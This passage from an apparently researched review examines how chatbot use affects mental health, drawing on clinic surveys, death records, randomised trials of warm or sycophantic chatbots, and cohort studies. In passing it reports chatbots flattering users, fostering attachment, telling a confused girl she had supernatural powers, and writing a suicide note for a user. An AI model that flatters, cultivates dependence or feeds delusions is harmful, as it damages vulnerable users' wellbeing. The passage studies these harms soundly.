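Searches of notes can miss much of patients' chatbot use. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that a clinic in Essen, Germany, asked new psychotherapy outpatients between October 2025 and March 2026 whether they had ever consulted an AI chatbot about mental health. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30.1%) said yes. In Denmark, the notes mentioned a chatbot for only 126 of 54,000 patients, or 0.23%. The main reason for this more than hundredfold gap is surely that the Essen clinic asked patients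 about chatbots. The Danish search also started before ChatGPT existed and covered a different mix of patients, but these differences can hardly explain so large a gap.

Another 236 patients skipped the question. If none of them had consulted a chatbot, the true share would be 23%, and if all of them had, it would be 46%. The researchers predicted from age, sex and diagnosis that 29.5% of the non-respondents were users. This prediction is reliable only if patients who wanted to hide their chatbot use were no more likely than others to skip the question.

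The clinic also asked users whether they had turned to a chatbot in what they considered a personal crisis. Of the 197 who answered, 121 had, and 82 of those found it unhelpful, although users generally rated chatbots positively. Clinical notes would rarely record this, because patients are unlikely to mention an unhelpful chatbot unless asked.

Surveys of clinicians are a weaker substitute for asking patients. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) cites an American Psychological Association survey in which 77% of 1,200 psychologists had treated patients who used AI for mental health support. Even a small share of patients could produce that figure. If each psychologist had treated 50 patients and only 3% of all patients used AI in this way, about 78% of psychologists would have had at least one such patient. At the Essen rate of 30%, practically all of them would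 have, so many of the psychologists who reported none probably had patients whose AI use they didn't know about. The survey also didn't measure whether AI use harmed patients.

Patients often don't disclose their chatbot use. Kahlon and colleagues describe a November 2025 survey of Americans aged 12 to 21 in which 63.3% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody. Yet these users were more likely than other young people to have recently discussed their mental health with a doctor, so many doctors had a chance to ask about chatbot use.

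Several clinicians have suggested questions to ask patients about chatbot use. Shah and Morrin propose asking which models a patient uses, how often, for what purposes, and how this affects the patient's work and relationships. A 2025 commentary in *Psychiatric Times* recommends adding a permanent field for chatbot use to the forms for first and follow-up visits. It also recommends asking whether the patient has discussed methods of suicide or violence with a chatbot.

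The wording of the question matters. The Danish researcher's patient who was writing a thesis might have answered no to the Essen question, because he first used the chatbot for coursework and then for advice on self-development. A better opening question would be "Do you use AI chatbots, and for how long on a typical day?", followed by one about personal conversations. Some patients are too ill to answer, so clinicians also need to ask relatives. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old London girl who arrived at an emergency department confused, sleepless and hearing voices. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of chatbot messages, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, so the chatbot was only one possible cause.

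Two minutes of questions for each of Vanderbilt's 215,712 patients would take about 7,200 hours over the 40 months, only a little more than one full-time job at a large medical centre. The researchers would then know how many patients used chatbots and could compare users with non-users. Their present method can't do this because when a note doesn't mention a chatbot, the patient may never have used one, or nobody may have asked.

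### What coroners record

People who die by suicide without ever seeing a psychiatrist are missing from all these records. *What Can Be Learnt from Coroners' Inquests* (Carter, 2026) explains that a coroner in England and Wales must establish who died, and how, when and where. The coroner must also issue a "prevention of future deaths" report if the investigation raises concern that circumstances creating a risk of further deaths will continue, and that someone should act.

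Gritt (2025), in *Leo Barber*, is a report that a London coroner sent to Google after a child's suicide. The coroner concluded that a website had probably reinforced the child's decision to die. According to the text on the website InquestIQ, the police could examine the child's online activity only because the parents supplied usernames and passwords. The case did not involve a chatbot, but investigators would face the same obstacle with a private chat log.

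The judiciary's website files coroners' reports under categories such as "Suicide" and "Child Death" but has no category for the internet, so someone looking for deaths that involved a chatbot would have to search the text of the reports. Molly Rose Foundation's *Missed chances, lost lives* (2025) did this for another online suicide risk and found 40 reports that raised it. Individual coroners had noticed the danger, much as individual doctors noticed thalidomide's effects, but the pattern across their reports is useful only if someone is responsible for compiling them. The foundation wants a national body to follow up such warnings.

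### What American death records leave out

The main American source is the National Violent Death Reporting System (NVDRS), run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). State staff combine death certificates with reports from police and coroners or medical examiners, then code the circumstances using a national manual. The South Carolina Department of Public Health's *SCVDRS SUDORS Pocket Guide* (2020) shows what investigators look for: trouble at work or in relationships, earlier suicide attempts, a recent crisis, a suicide note, and whether the person had recently disclosed suicidal thoughts and to whom.

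Chatbot use doesn't fit easily into this list. The CDC's *National Violent Death Reporting System* manual (version 6.0, January 2022) predates ChatGPT's launch by ten months. The CDC has since issued version 6.1 but doesn't appear to have added a standard code for chatbot use. Staff can record an "other crisis" when no standard circumstance fits, but talking to a chatbot is not in itself a crisis. The question about disclosure is more promising, because "to whom" could include a chatbot.

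Some people tell only a chatbot that they are suicidal. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at age 29. Neither her parents nor her therapist knew that she was suicidal. Months later, a friend looked at her laptop and found a log of nearly 1,800 pages in which she had told ChatGPT. An investigation that relied on interviews with her family and therapist would have missed this disclosure. It would have recorded that she left a note, but not that ChatGPT had written it.

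Her mother believes that without the chatbot she would have confided in someone and might still be alive. The log can't show whether this is true, and it includes advice to seek professional help and call a crisis line. It does show that she disclosed her suicidal thoughts, when she did so and how the chatbot replied, and a death record could include all three.

The system's written narratives may already mention other such cases. *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (2025) sorted the online activities described in NVDRS narratives on young people into 12 themes, using a language model to find them on a large scale. A similar search for chatbots would take little work and need no new code. However, it would find only what investigators had looked into and recorded, so an increase could just mean that more of them had started checking phones.

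The other drawback is delay. The latest annual summary listed in CDC's *About these resources* covers deaths in 2022 and came out in 2025. ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, so the summary includes only about a month of deaths after the launch. *Research Domain Criteria and Deaths by Suicide* (2026), which used language models to score death narratives for signs of mental illness, analysed deaths from 2020 and 2021. At this pace, the system could confirm a trend years later, but it would be too slow to warn people about a software update released the previous month.

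### Putting the same question to the living

A code that recorded only whether the person had used a chatbot would be almost useless. More than 49,000 Americans died by suicide in 2023, according to the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials' *Building Smarter Suicide Prevention Policy* (2026). About half of adults now use chatbots, so if as many people died in a year now, we would expect about 24,000 of them to be users even if chatbots had no effect on suicide.

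A better question is whether the person had discussed suicidal thoughts with a chatbot in the month before death. The answers should be "yes", "no" and "not checked", because combining the last two would make chatbots look less involved wherever investigators were less thorough. Unlocking a phone for every death would be expensive. The suicide fatality review teams that ASTHO describes, in which health and public safety staff study deaths in detail, could start with a smaller number of deaths and read the chat logs where families agree.

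Investigators would then need to know how common it is for living people to discuss suicidal thoughts with a chatbot. A finding that 10% of those who died had done so would be little evidence of harm if 10% of equally suicidal people who survived had done the same. A national health survey could supply the comparison if it asked about suicidal thoughts and chatbots in the same interview, using the same wording as the death record.

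No health agency appears to have added a standing question of this kind to a national health survey, so the available figures come from pollsters and academics, whose questions can change between surveys. The share of young Americans who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in about a year, but Kahlon and colleagues warn that the wording had changed slightly. An agency could avoid this problem by keeping its wording fixed. Adding two or three questions to an existing survey costs far less than starting a new one, though it leaves less space for other topics.

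Such a survey would measure use much better than rare harms. With 5,000 respondents, it could estimate the share who confide in chatbots to within about one percentage point. But if half the respondents used chatbots and one user in 1,000 had become delusional, it would find only two or three cases, or fewer given that some people with delusions would be too ill to take part.

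## Experiments on dose and response

A randomised trial comes much closer than medical records or surveys to showing how a person would have fared without the chatbot. Researchers assign people to different conditions by chance, so the groups start out alike on average, and any later difference between them probably comes from the conditions. This deals with both confounding and reverse causation. If the researchers also vary the amount of exposure, they can measure the dose-response relationship, which is how the size or probability of an effect changes with that amount.

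### What counts as a dose

A drug's dose is measured in milligrams. The obvious equivalent for a chatbot is time spent using it, but there are other measures, such as the number of messages. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, chose minutes over messages because someone typing may put several questions into one message, while someone speaking asks them one at a time. But minutes don't distinguish an hour spent fixing a spreadsheet from an hour spent discussing a divorce. A weekly total also hides the difference between ten minutes every day and 70 minutes on Sunday.

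*Living with AI Companions* (2026) used a seven-item Chatbot Intensity Scale to study users of Character.AI. The scale covers time per day, the number of chatbots the user feels able to talk to about private matters, whether chatting is part of everyday life, and pride in telling people about it. It probably describes a user's involvement better than minutes of use do. But feeling at ease with a chatbot is partly a result of using it, so the scale mixes exposure with outcome. Researchers also could not assign participants a level of pride in an experiment.

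The dose can also be how strongly a chatbot behaves in a certain way. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people used chatbots with different levels of sycophancy to discuss opinions for up to seven turns or to get feedback on emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours. The choice of dose affects the remedy, since people can use the chatbot less if harm depends on minutes of use, and the company can change the product if harm depends on sycophancy.

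### Three possible curves

The invented numbers in the table illustrate three shapes a dose-response relationship could take. Each cell gives the extra cases of some harm per 1,000 users a year.

| Daily use | Linear | Threshold at 2 hours | Hump-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 hours | 8 | 8 | 2 |

Suppose a two-hour limit makes four-hour users stop at two hours. If the curve is linear, their extra cases fall from 8 to 4 per 1,000. No amount of use is safe in this case, so choosing a limit means weighing harm against the benefits of use. If there is a threshold at two hours, the same limit removes the harm entirely, and a stricter limit would prevent no more cases. If the curve is hump-shaped, the limit triples the harm.

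A hump-shaped response seems unlikely for minutes of use, but it is plausible for a behaviour such as warmth, because an overly warm chatbot may put people off. Trials need several doses to detect a hump. Researchers who compared only four hours of use with none would find 2 extra cases per 1,000 and miss the peak of 6.

### Five levels of warmth

The best dose-response trial so far varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged a relationship with its user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that anyone can download and modify. Such a model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it produces a reply. The researchers trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations makes the replies warmer and more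 personal, and subtracting it makes them colder and more formal. The researchers set the strength by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The warmest version joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering the model, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model, at settings somewhat stronger than the trial's, shifted by less than a quarter of a point, so participants couldn't easily change their own dose.

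The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional topics or British politics, and to use a model with or without a memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later.

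The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones. The first six rows use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two use standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores vary.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Finding the chatbot engaging | +7.4 |
| Liking it | +5.4 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
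| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (no clear difference) |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (no clear difference) |

Attachment rose with warmth up to the moderately warm setting of 0.5, then fell. The settings were half a unit apart, so the true peak could be some way to either side. Kirk and colleagues also had another language model rate 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model scored about 0.28. If that rating is right, making a typical 2025 chatbot a little warmer would increase attachment, while making it as warm as possible might reduce it.

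The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. In separate tests, the share of sycophantic answers rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. Some of the effect attributed to relationship-seeking in the trial may therefore come from flattery.

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk by 62%, to 4 points. Slightly more than half of that change came from rising ratings of the cold versions, which gained 0.19 points a session, while ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session.

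Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose over the month by about 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with warmer models. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" growing while "liking" fades, a pattern known from addiction research. But most of the rise came in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good. Participants may have felt sadder about that without having become more dependent on the models.

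The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could finish immediately or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that about 28% said goodbye after one session. The month-long users were therefore roughly 1.6 times as likely to say goodbye, not twice as likely, as the paper states. The researchers did not randomly assign participants to one session or a month of use, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

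Warmth made no detectable difference to health. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, which rules out all but very small average differences between warm and cold versions of the chatbot over four weeks. This result doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, because both groups used one.

The topic of conversation did matter slightly. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed politics. A change of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. Compared with people who had only one session, the political group had improved by 0.09 SD and the emotional group had hardly changed. The emotional conversations may therefore have done no harm, but lacked some benefit that the political ones had. The comparison with the one-session group was again not randomised.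 The paper's interval for the political group, 0.08 to 0.25, also isn't centred on 0.09, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

### One more case for every 23 people

The number needed to harm (NNH) is how many people must be exposed for one more of them to be harmed than would have been otherwise:

NNH = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting from it had risen or fallen. In 23.0% of participants, sadness rose while liking fell, a pattern the researchers called "decoupled dependency". It was more common with warm versions of the chatbot than with cold ones (odds ratio 1.28, number needed to harm 23).

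An odds ratio compares odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. To get from 1.28 to 23 we need to know how common the pattern was among users of the cold versions, and a figure of about 21% fits:

- The odds with a cold version are 0.21 / 0.79 = 0.266.
- The odds with a warm version are 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340.
- Odds of 0.340 correspond to a risk of 0.340 / 1.340 = 25.4%.
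- The difference is 4.4 percentage points, and 1 / 0.044 is about 23.

The same odds ratio gives a much larger NNH when the outcome is rare. If an outcome occurred in 1 in 10,000 people using a cold chatbot, an odds ratio of 1.28 would mean one extra case for about every 36,000 people exposed. Quoting the NNH of 23 in a discussion of psychosis or suicide is therefore a serious mistake.

The "harm" here is also not an illness. The classification uses only the direction of each change, so someone who found the chatbot slightly duller each week and felt a bit sad when the study ended would qualify. Part of the result follows almost automatically from the averages, because liking tended to fall with the warm versions and rise with the cold ones. The estimate is imprecise, too. The researchers tested only for an increase and got a p-value of 0.025, so an ordinary 95% interval would stretch from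 almost no difference to nearly 9 percentage points. The true NNH could be as low as 12 or too high to matter. The estimate was firmer, with an NNH of 11, in a comparison of people who had emotional conversations with a warm version and people who had political conversations with a cold one.

An NNH based on the health scores would be more meaningful. Suppose that 5% of people score badly enough on emotional health to need treatment, and that emotional conversations lower everyone's score by 0.06 SD relative to political ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the share needing treatment rises to about 5.6%, which gives an NNH of roughly 150. Among hundreds of millions of users, one more person needing treatment for every 150 would be a lot of people. But the trial measured only the average, so it can't show whether everyone's score fell a little, as this calculation assumes, or a few people's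 scores fell a lot.

### Assigned use and chosen use

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran the 981-participant trial in the review by Diel and colleagues. Participants used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine groups, which combined three kinds of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

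According to the abstract of the revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the trial's randomly assigned conditions had no significant effects. The first version, from March 2025, had reported that people with voice chatbots ended up less lonely and less dependent than people with text. That analysis adjusted for the time each person spent with the chatbot, which undermines the randomisation. Participants averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text, so comparing people who spent six minutes a day with each means comparing typical voice users with unusually keen text users, who may have been lonelier or more prone to dependence to begin with.

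People who used the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, and this result drew the most attention. The researchers gave everyone the same instruction rather than assigning amounts of use, and daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. The analysis accounted for how lonely each person was at the start, but not for what happened afterwards. A breakup in the second week, for example, could have increased both a person's loneliness and their time with ChatGPT. Although the trial was randomised, this finding is a correlation, and it is no stronger than one from a good survey that follows people over time.

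Loneliness also fell slightly across the whole group during the month. Since everyone used a chatbot, we can't tell whether the chatbot or the season was responsible.

To find the dose-response curve for time spent with a chatbot, researchers would have to assign people to, say, 5, 30 or 120 minutes a day and check that they complied. None of the trials described here did so.

### What the chatbot replaces

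Trials that compare one chatbot with another can't show whether people would be better off without any. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) addressed this by assigning 183 Americans to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends.

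The trial, which 155 people completed, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or more, so it could easily have missed effects as small as those in the larger trials. The Replika users did differ in one way, reporting a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks, though not after three.

Four weeks after the trial ended, 62% of the word-game group said they had continued to play, while 22% of the Replika group said they had continued to chat. By this measure the games were more habit-forming. But continuing is a weak sign of dependence, since many people do a crossword every morning without harm. An average also gives little information about the few people who might become very attached. Six of the 65 Replika users who answered were still chatting, and the trial can't show whether any of them had lost control over their use.

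People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger, mostly good effects on their social lives. But their scores on a separate questionnaire about social health had not changed more than other people's, so they may have been describing how they felt about Replika more than what it had done for them.

A much larger French trial points towards harm. In *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) registered a plan to ask some people to have a personal conversation with an AI every day for 28 days while the rest carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the results for 12,365 adults. Those who talked to the AI enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the others. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

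This trial is the best evidence so far that daily personal conversations with a chatbot can make an ordinary adult slightly worse off. "Slightly" is a guess, because Osmonbekov gives the direction of the effects but not their size. A trial this large can reliably detect a difference as small as 0.05 SD, so the effects could be real and still too small for most people to notice.

The French comparison group had no daily task, so the cause of the change is unclear. Spending time every day on one's problems might encourage brooding, whether with a chatbot or in a diary. Fréget similarly suggests that an AI conversation may sometimes prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out. The slightly worse result for emotional topics in the British trial fits this explanation. A third group writing about the same topics in a diary would help separate the effect of the chatbot from that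 of the topic.

Other experiments have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a companion chatbot reduced loneliness over a week, mostly on the first day. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a wellness chatbot at several universities and found that loneliness fell faster among students who had it than among those who didn't. These results may be compatible with the French ones. People can feel less lonely just after a conversation and still be lonelier at the end of the month, and a chatbot built to encourage healthy habits is a different exposure from a general one. In the British trial, warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but the improvement shrank over the weeks and had no measurable effect on health.

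Whether a chatbot is a good remedy for loneliness also depends on the alternative. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a study in which texting every day with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of sycophancy by assigning 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. The AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks, often about doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70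 for the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 SD. The two groups did not differ in time spent with other people or in emotional well-being. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so another team should repeat the finding before anyone relies on it.

### A few hours of conversation

The doses in these trials were very small compared with those in the worst cases. Five to ten minutes on each of 20 weekdays adds up to about 100 to 200 minutes. The average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial spent about two and a half hours with ChatGPT over the month. Ms A spent much of a night with it before she became delusional, and the Danish student who became manic had used it heavily for eight weeks. If harm begins only at several hours of use a day, all these trials were below that threshold.

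Most of the volunteers were also ordinary adults who could keep to a schedule and fill in surveys, which someone on the verge of psychosis might not manage. Guingrich and Graziano compared 31 more vulnerable Replika users with 47 others and found no difference in how much the app had affected their social lives, but groups that small could reveal only a large difference. Researchers can enrol unwell people when the chatbot is meant to help them. Psychiatric News (2025) describes a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, in 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. The results can't show how a general chatbot would affect the same people.

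The models are a further limitation. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and newer chatbots may be less sycophantic or better at remembering their users. Longer trials are even more likely to be out of date by the time they finish, although only long trials can show whether small effects grow or fade. The Oxford Internet Institute's project *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, which runs until December 2026, includes a randomised trial, lasting several months, of whether prolonged use changes how people see and treat one another.

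### How large a trial of rare harms would have to be

Trials measure loneliness and attachment partly because everyone has a score. Suicide attempts and psychotic episodes are so rare that a trial needs enormous groups to detect even a large increase. Let *p*₀ be the risk in the comparison group and *p*₁ the risk in the exposed group. A standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

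n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose a chatbot doubles the risk of some outcome from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 during the trial. The formula gives about 235,000 people per group, or 470,000 in total. The French trial had 12,365 people, so there would probably be about one case in the exposed group and one or none in the other.

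Even 470,000 participants may be too few. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 over a year and the trial lasts four weeks, the risk during the trial is 13 times lower and the number of participants needed rises to about 6 million. Paying 470,000 people the $110 that participants earned in the Replika trial would cost about $52 million.

Recruiting people at higher risk would make the trial much smaller, as the table shows. But it wouldn't reduce the number of people harmed.

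| Risk without exposure | People needed to detect a doubling | Extra cases expected in the exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,600 | 23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 23 |

The last column shows why such a trial would be unethical. If the chatbot doubles the risk, the trial can succeed only by causing about 23 additional suicide attempts or psychotic episodes. An ethics committee would not approve that for a product people can avoid. It would rightly insist on excluding vulnerable people, watching for distress and stopping early, and each precaution would make the harm harder to detect. In the British trial, participants could press a button to report harm and end a conversation at any time.

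A trial of a safeguard is easier to justify. Testing whether a new feature cuts a risk from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 also takes 470,000 people, but nobody receives a chatbot more dangerous than the one already on sale. Companies routinely test changes on randomly chosen users, and 470,000 is about 0.04% of the people who use ChatGPT in a week. The obstacle would be finding out which participants were later admitted to hospital.

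## Surveys, cohorts and natural experiments

No trial assigned people to smoke for 20 years, so the evidence against cigarettes came mostly from observational studies, which compare people who chose their own exposure. It was convincing partly because smokers developed lung cancer at ten or more times the rate of non-smokers, and hardly any other difference between the groups could explain such a large gap. Observational studies of chatbots have found much smaller associations, which could result from modest differences between users and non-users.

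To plan such a study, epidemiologists often describe the trial they would run if they could, then make their comparison resemble it. For heavy chatbot use and depression, they would start with people who aren't depressed, record who begins to use a chatbot heavily, and follow everyone from the same date. Excluding people who are already depressed reduces the risk of reverse causation. They would also adjust for confounders by comparing people of similar age, income and earlier health, but they can adjust only for confounders that have been measured. Selection bias can also distort the results if the people who enter or stay in the study differ from the rest in ways related to both heavy chatbot use and depression.

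### Daily use and depression

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, analysed a survey of 20,847 adults from April and May 2025. Participants reported how often they used AI and completed the PHQ-9, which scores depressive symptoms from 0 to 27. Among daily users, 32.0% scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for factors such as age, gender, education and income, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of scoring 10 or more (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46).

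Among daily users, more frequent use was not associated with more depression. Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher for depression, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. The confidence intervals overlap so much that a moderate dose-response relationship remains possible, and frequency may not reflect time spent, since one long conversation can take longer than ten quick questions. But we would also expect a flat result if daily users differed from other people in some way unrelated to AI's effects.

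A history of mental illness could be that difference. Suppose 60% of people with an earlier psychiatric diagnosis score 10 or more, compared with 15% of people without one, and AI has no effect. If 37% of daily users and 25% of everyone else have such a diagnosis, daily users would have 1.3 times the odds of moderate depression, which is enough to explain the whole observed association. Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, and that depression may lead people to use AI more.

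The researchers adjusted for social media use, which made little difference. However, only about 20% of their participants counted as daily social media users, a surprisingly low figure for American adults, so the adjustment may not have removed much confounding. The participants were also volunteers from commercial survey panels. Weighting can make such a sample match the country on age and education, but not on unmeasured characteristics.

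The odds ratio was highest at ages 45 to 64 (1.54), and the association was not significant at ages 18 to 24, a group with only 214 daily users. The paper's summary nevertheless describes the association as particularly strong among younger users.

Personal use was associated with higher depression scores, while use for work or school was not. Cao, Zhai and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Frequency*, examined purpose more closely among 3,283 university students, mostly in Guangxi, China. Overall frequency of use was not clearly associated with depressive symptoms, but several purposes were. The table gives standardised coefficients, which express each association in standard deviations. A positive coefficient means more symptoms.

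| Purpose | Association with depressive symptoms |
|---|---|
| Searching for information | −0.089 |
| Translation | −0.058 |
| Creative work | −0.048 |
| Chat or companionship | +0.039 |
| Programming | +0.057 |
| Help with writing | +0.060 |

These coefficients are all small. Programming also had a larger coefficient than companionship, which suggests that the differences partly reflect who uses AI for each purpose. For example, computing students may be under more pressure than language students.

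The result for overall frequency is weaker evidence than it seems. The survey measured how often students used AI for study or work, not how often the 19.3% who used it for chat or companionship did so. The average answer was also 4.27 on a scale where 5 meant almost every day, which left little variation to study.

The strongest association (0.235) was with agreeing that "When I cannot use AI, I feel anxious". Agreeing could be a sign of dependence, but generally anxious people may agree more readily, and they are also more likely to be depressed.

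### Heavy use and psychosis risk

Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 for *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. They used a 21-item questionnaire about unusual experiences and the distress these cause. A high score suggests that someone should see a clinician, but it is not a diagnosis.

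The 846 people who had used generative AI averaged 13.9 on the distress score, and the 106 who had never used it averaged 13.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the users, the 113 who used it several times a day averaged 21.8. The rest averaged 12.7, close to the average for non-users.

A threshold could explain this pattern, but reverse causation could explain it just as well, because people who lose sleep and withdraw from friends as a result of early symptoms have more time to use a chatbot. Users at elevated risk had about three times the odds of regarding a chatbot as a therapist, so some of them were probably looking for help. The survey took place only once, so it can't separate these explanations. It also didn't adjust these comparisons for confounders such as drug use or earlier trauma.

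The comparison with non-users is also imprecise because there were so few of them. Users' true average could be anywhere from nearly 3 points lower to 4 points higher. The abstract lists use of more than 30 minutes among the differences between the risk groups, but the results show no significant difference in session length (p = 0.23). This discrepancy matters because clinicians suspect long conversations in particular.

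### Following the same people for a year

A cohort study follows people over time, so it can show whether heavy use came before or after poor health. Folk and Dunn (2026) studied more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* They surveyed the participants four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

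The direction of the association depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. They call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is what we would expect, but the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness comes from only one question.

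*Living with AI Companions*, the study that used the Chatbot Intensity Scale, surveyed 1,182 adult American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It measured well-being with six questions on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and social support. The table shows its main results for intensity of use, again as standardised coefficients.

| Association | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
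|---|---|---|
| Intensity at the start and well-being a year later | −0.03 | −0.13 to 0.06 |
| Intensity and well-being, both a year later | −0.08 | −0.14 to −0.01 |
| Intensity and time with people in person, both a year later | −0.17 | −0.27 to −0.08 |
| Time with people in person and well-being, both a year later | +0.14 | +0.08 to +0.21 |

The first row is the only one in which use clearly came before the outcome, and the association there is indistinguishable from zero. That row excludes any effect that early use had through continued use. The researchers estimate this indirect effect at another −0.03, which would move someone from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 49th.

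The indirect estimate depends on the second row, where use and well-being were measured in the same questionnaire. Adjusting for well-being at the start can't account for a breakup or other setback during the year. The researchers asked about time with other people only at follow-up, so they can't tell whether chatbot use displaced any of it.

To test whether timing mattered, they replaced follow-up use with simulated values for use during the year, which blended the answers from the two surveys. The association stayed negative but weakened as the blend gave more weight to the first survey. They interpret this as a sign that the result is robust, but we would also expect this pattern if unhappiness at follow-up was driving use.

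The averages may hide larger effects in some groups. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes an earlier study from the same laboratory, in which well-being was lower among users with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. These are also the people most likely to turn to a chatbot because they are already unhappy.

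### The 743 people who did not come back

The Character.AI cohort lost 62.9% of its participants, but the loss is less worrying because most of them had not refused to continue. By the follow-up, 59.5% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website that had recruited them. Of the remaining 480 or so, 439 responded.

But the odds of returning were 37% lower for each standard deviation of more intense use at the start, and 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher well-being. The study was therefore especially likely to lose heavy users who felt fine, whose answers would have weakened the association. Some of them may have been careless respondents who gave high scores to everything, in which case losing them improved the data.

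The researchers used a Heckman correction, a statistical adjustment for drop-out. They estimated each person's chance of returning, then added a term derived from that estimate to their other models to account for hidden differences between those who stayed and those who left. The method works best if some variable affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The obvious candidate is the number of tasks each person had already completed on Prolific, since an increase of one standard deviation doubled the odds of returning. However, people who do thousands of online tasks may spend less time with others in person, which is one of the outcomes.

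A cruder check shows how much depends on the missing people. Suppose the association between intensity and well-being at follow-up was −0.08 among the 37% who returned and +0.05 among the 63% who didn't. The average would then be roughly zero:

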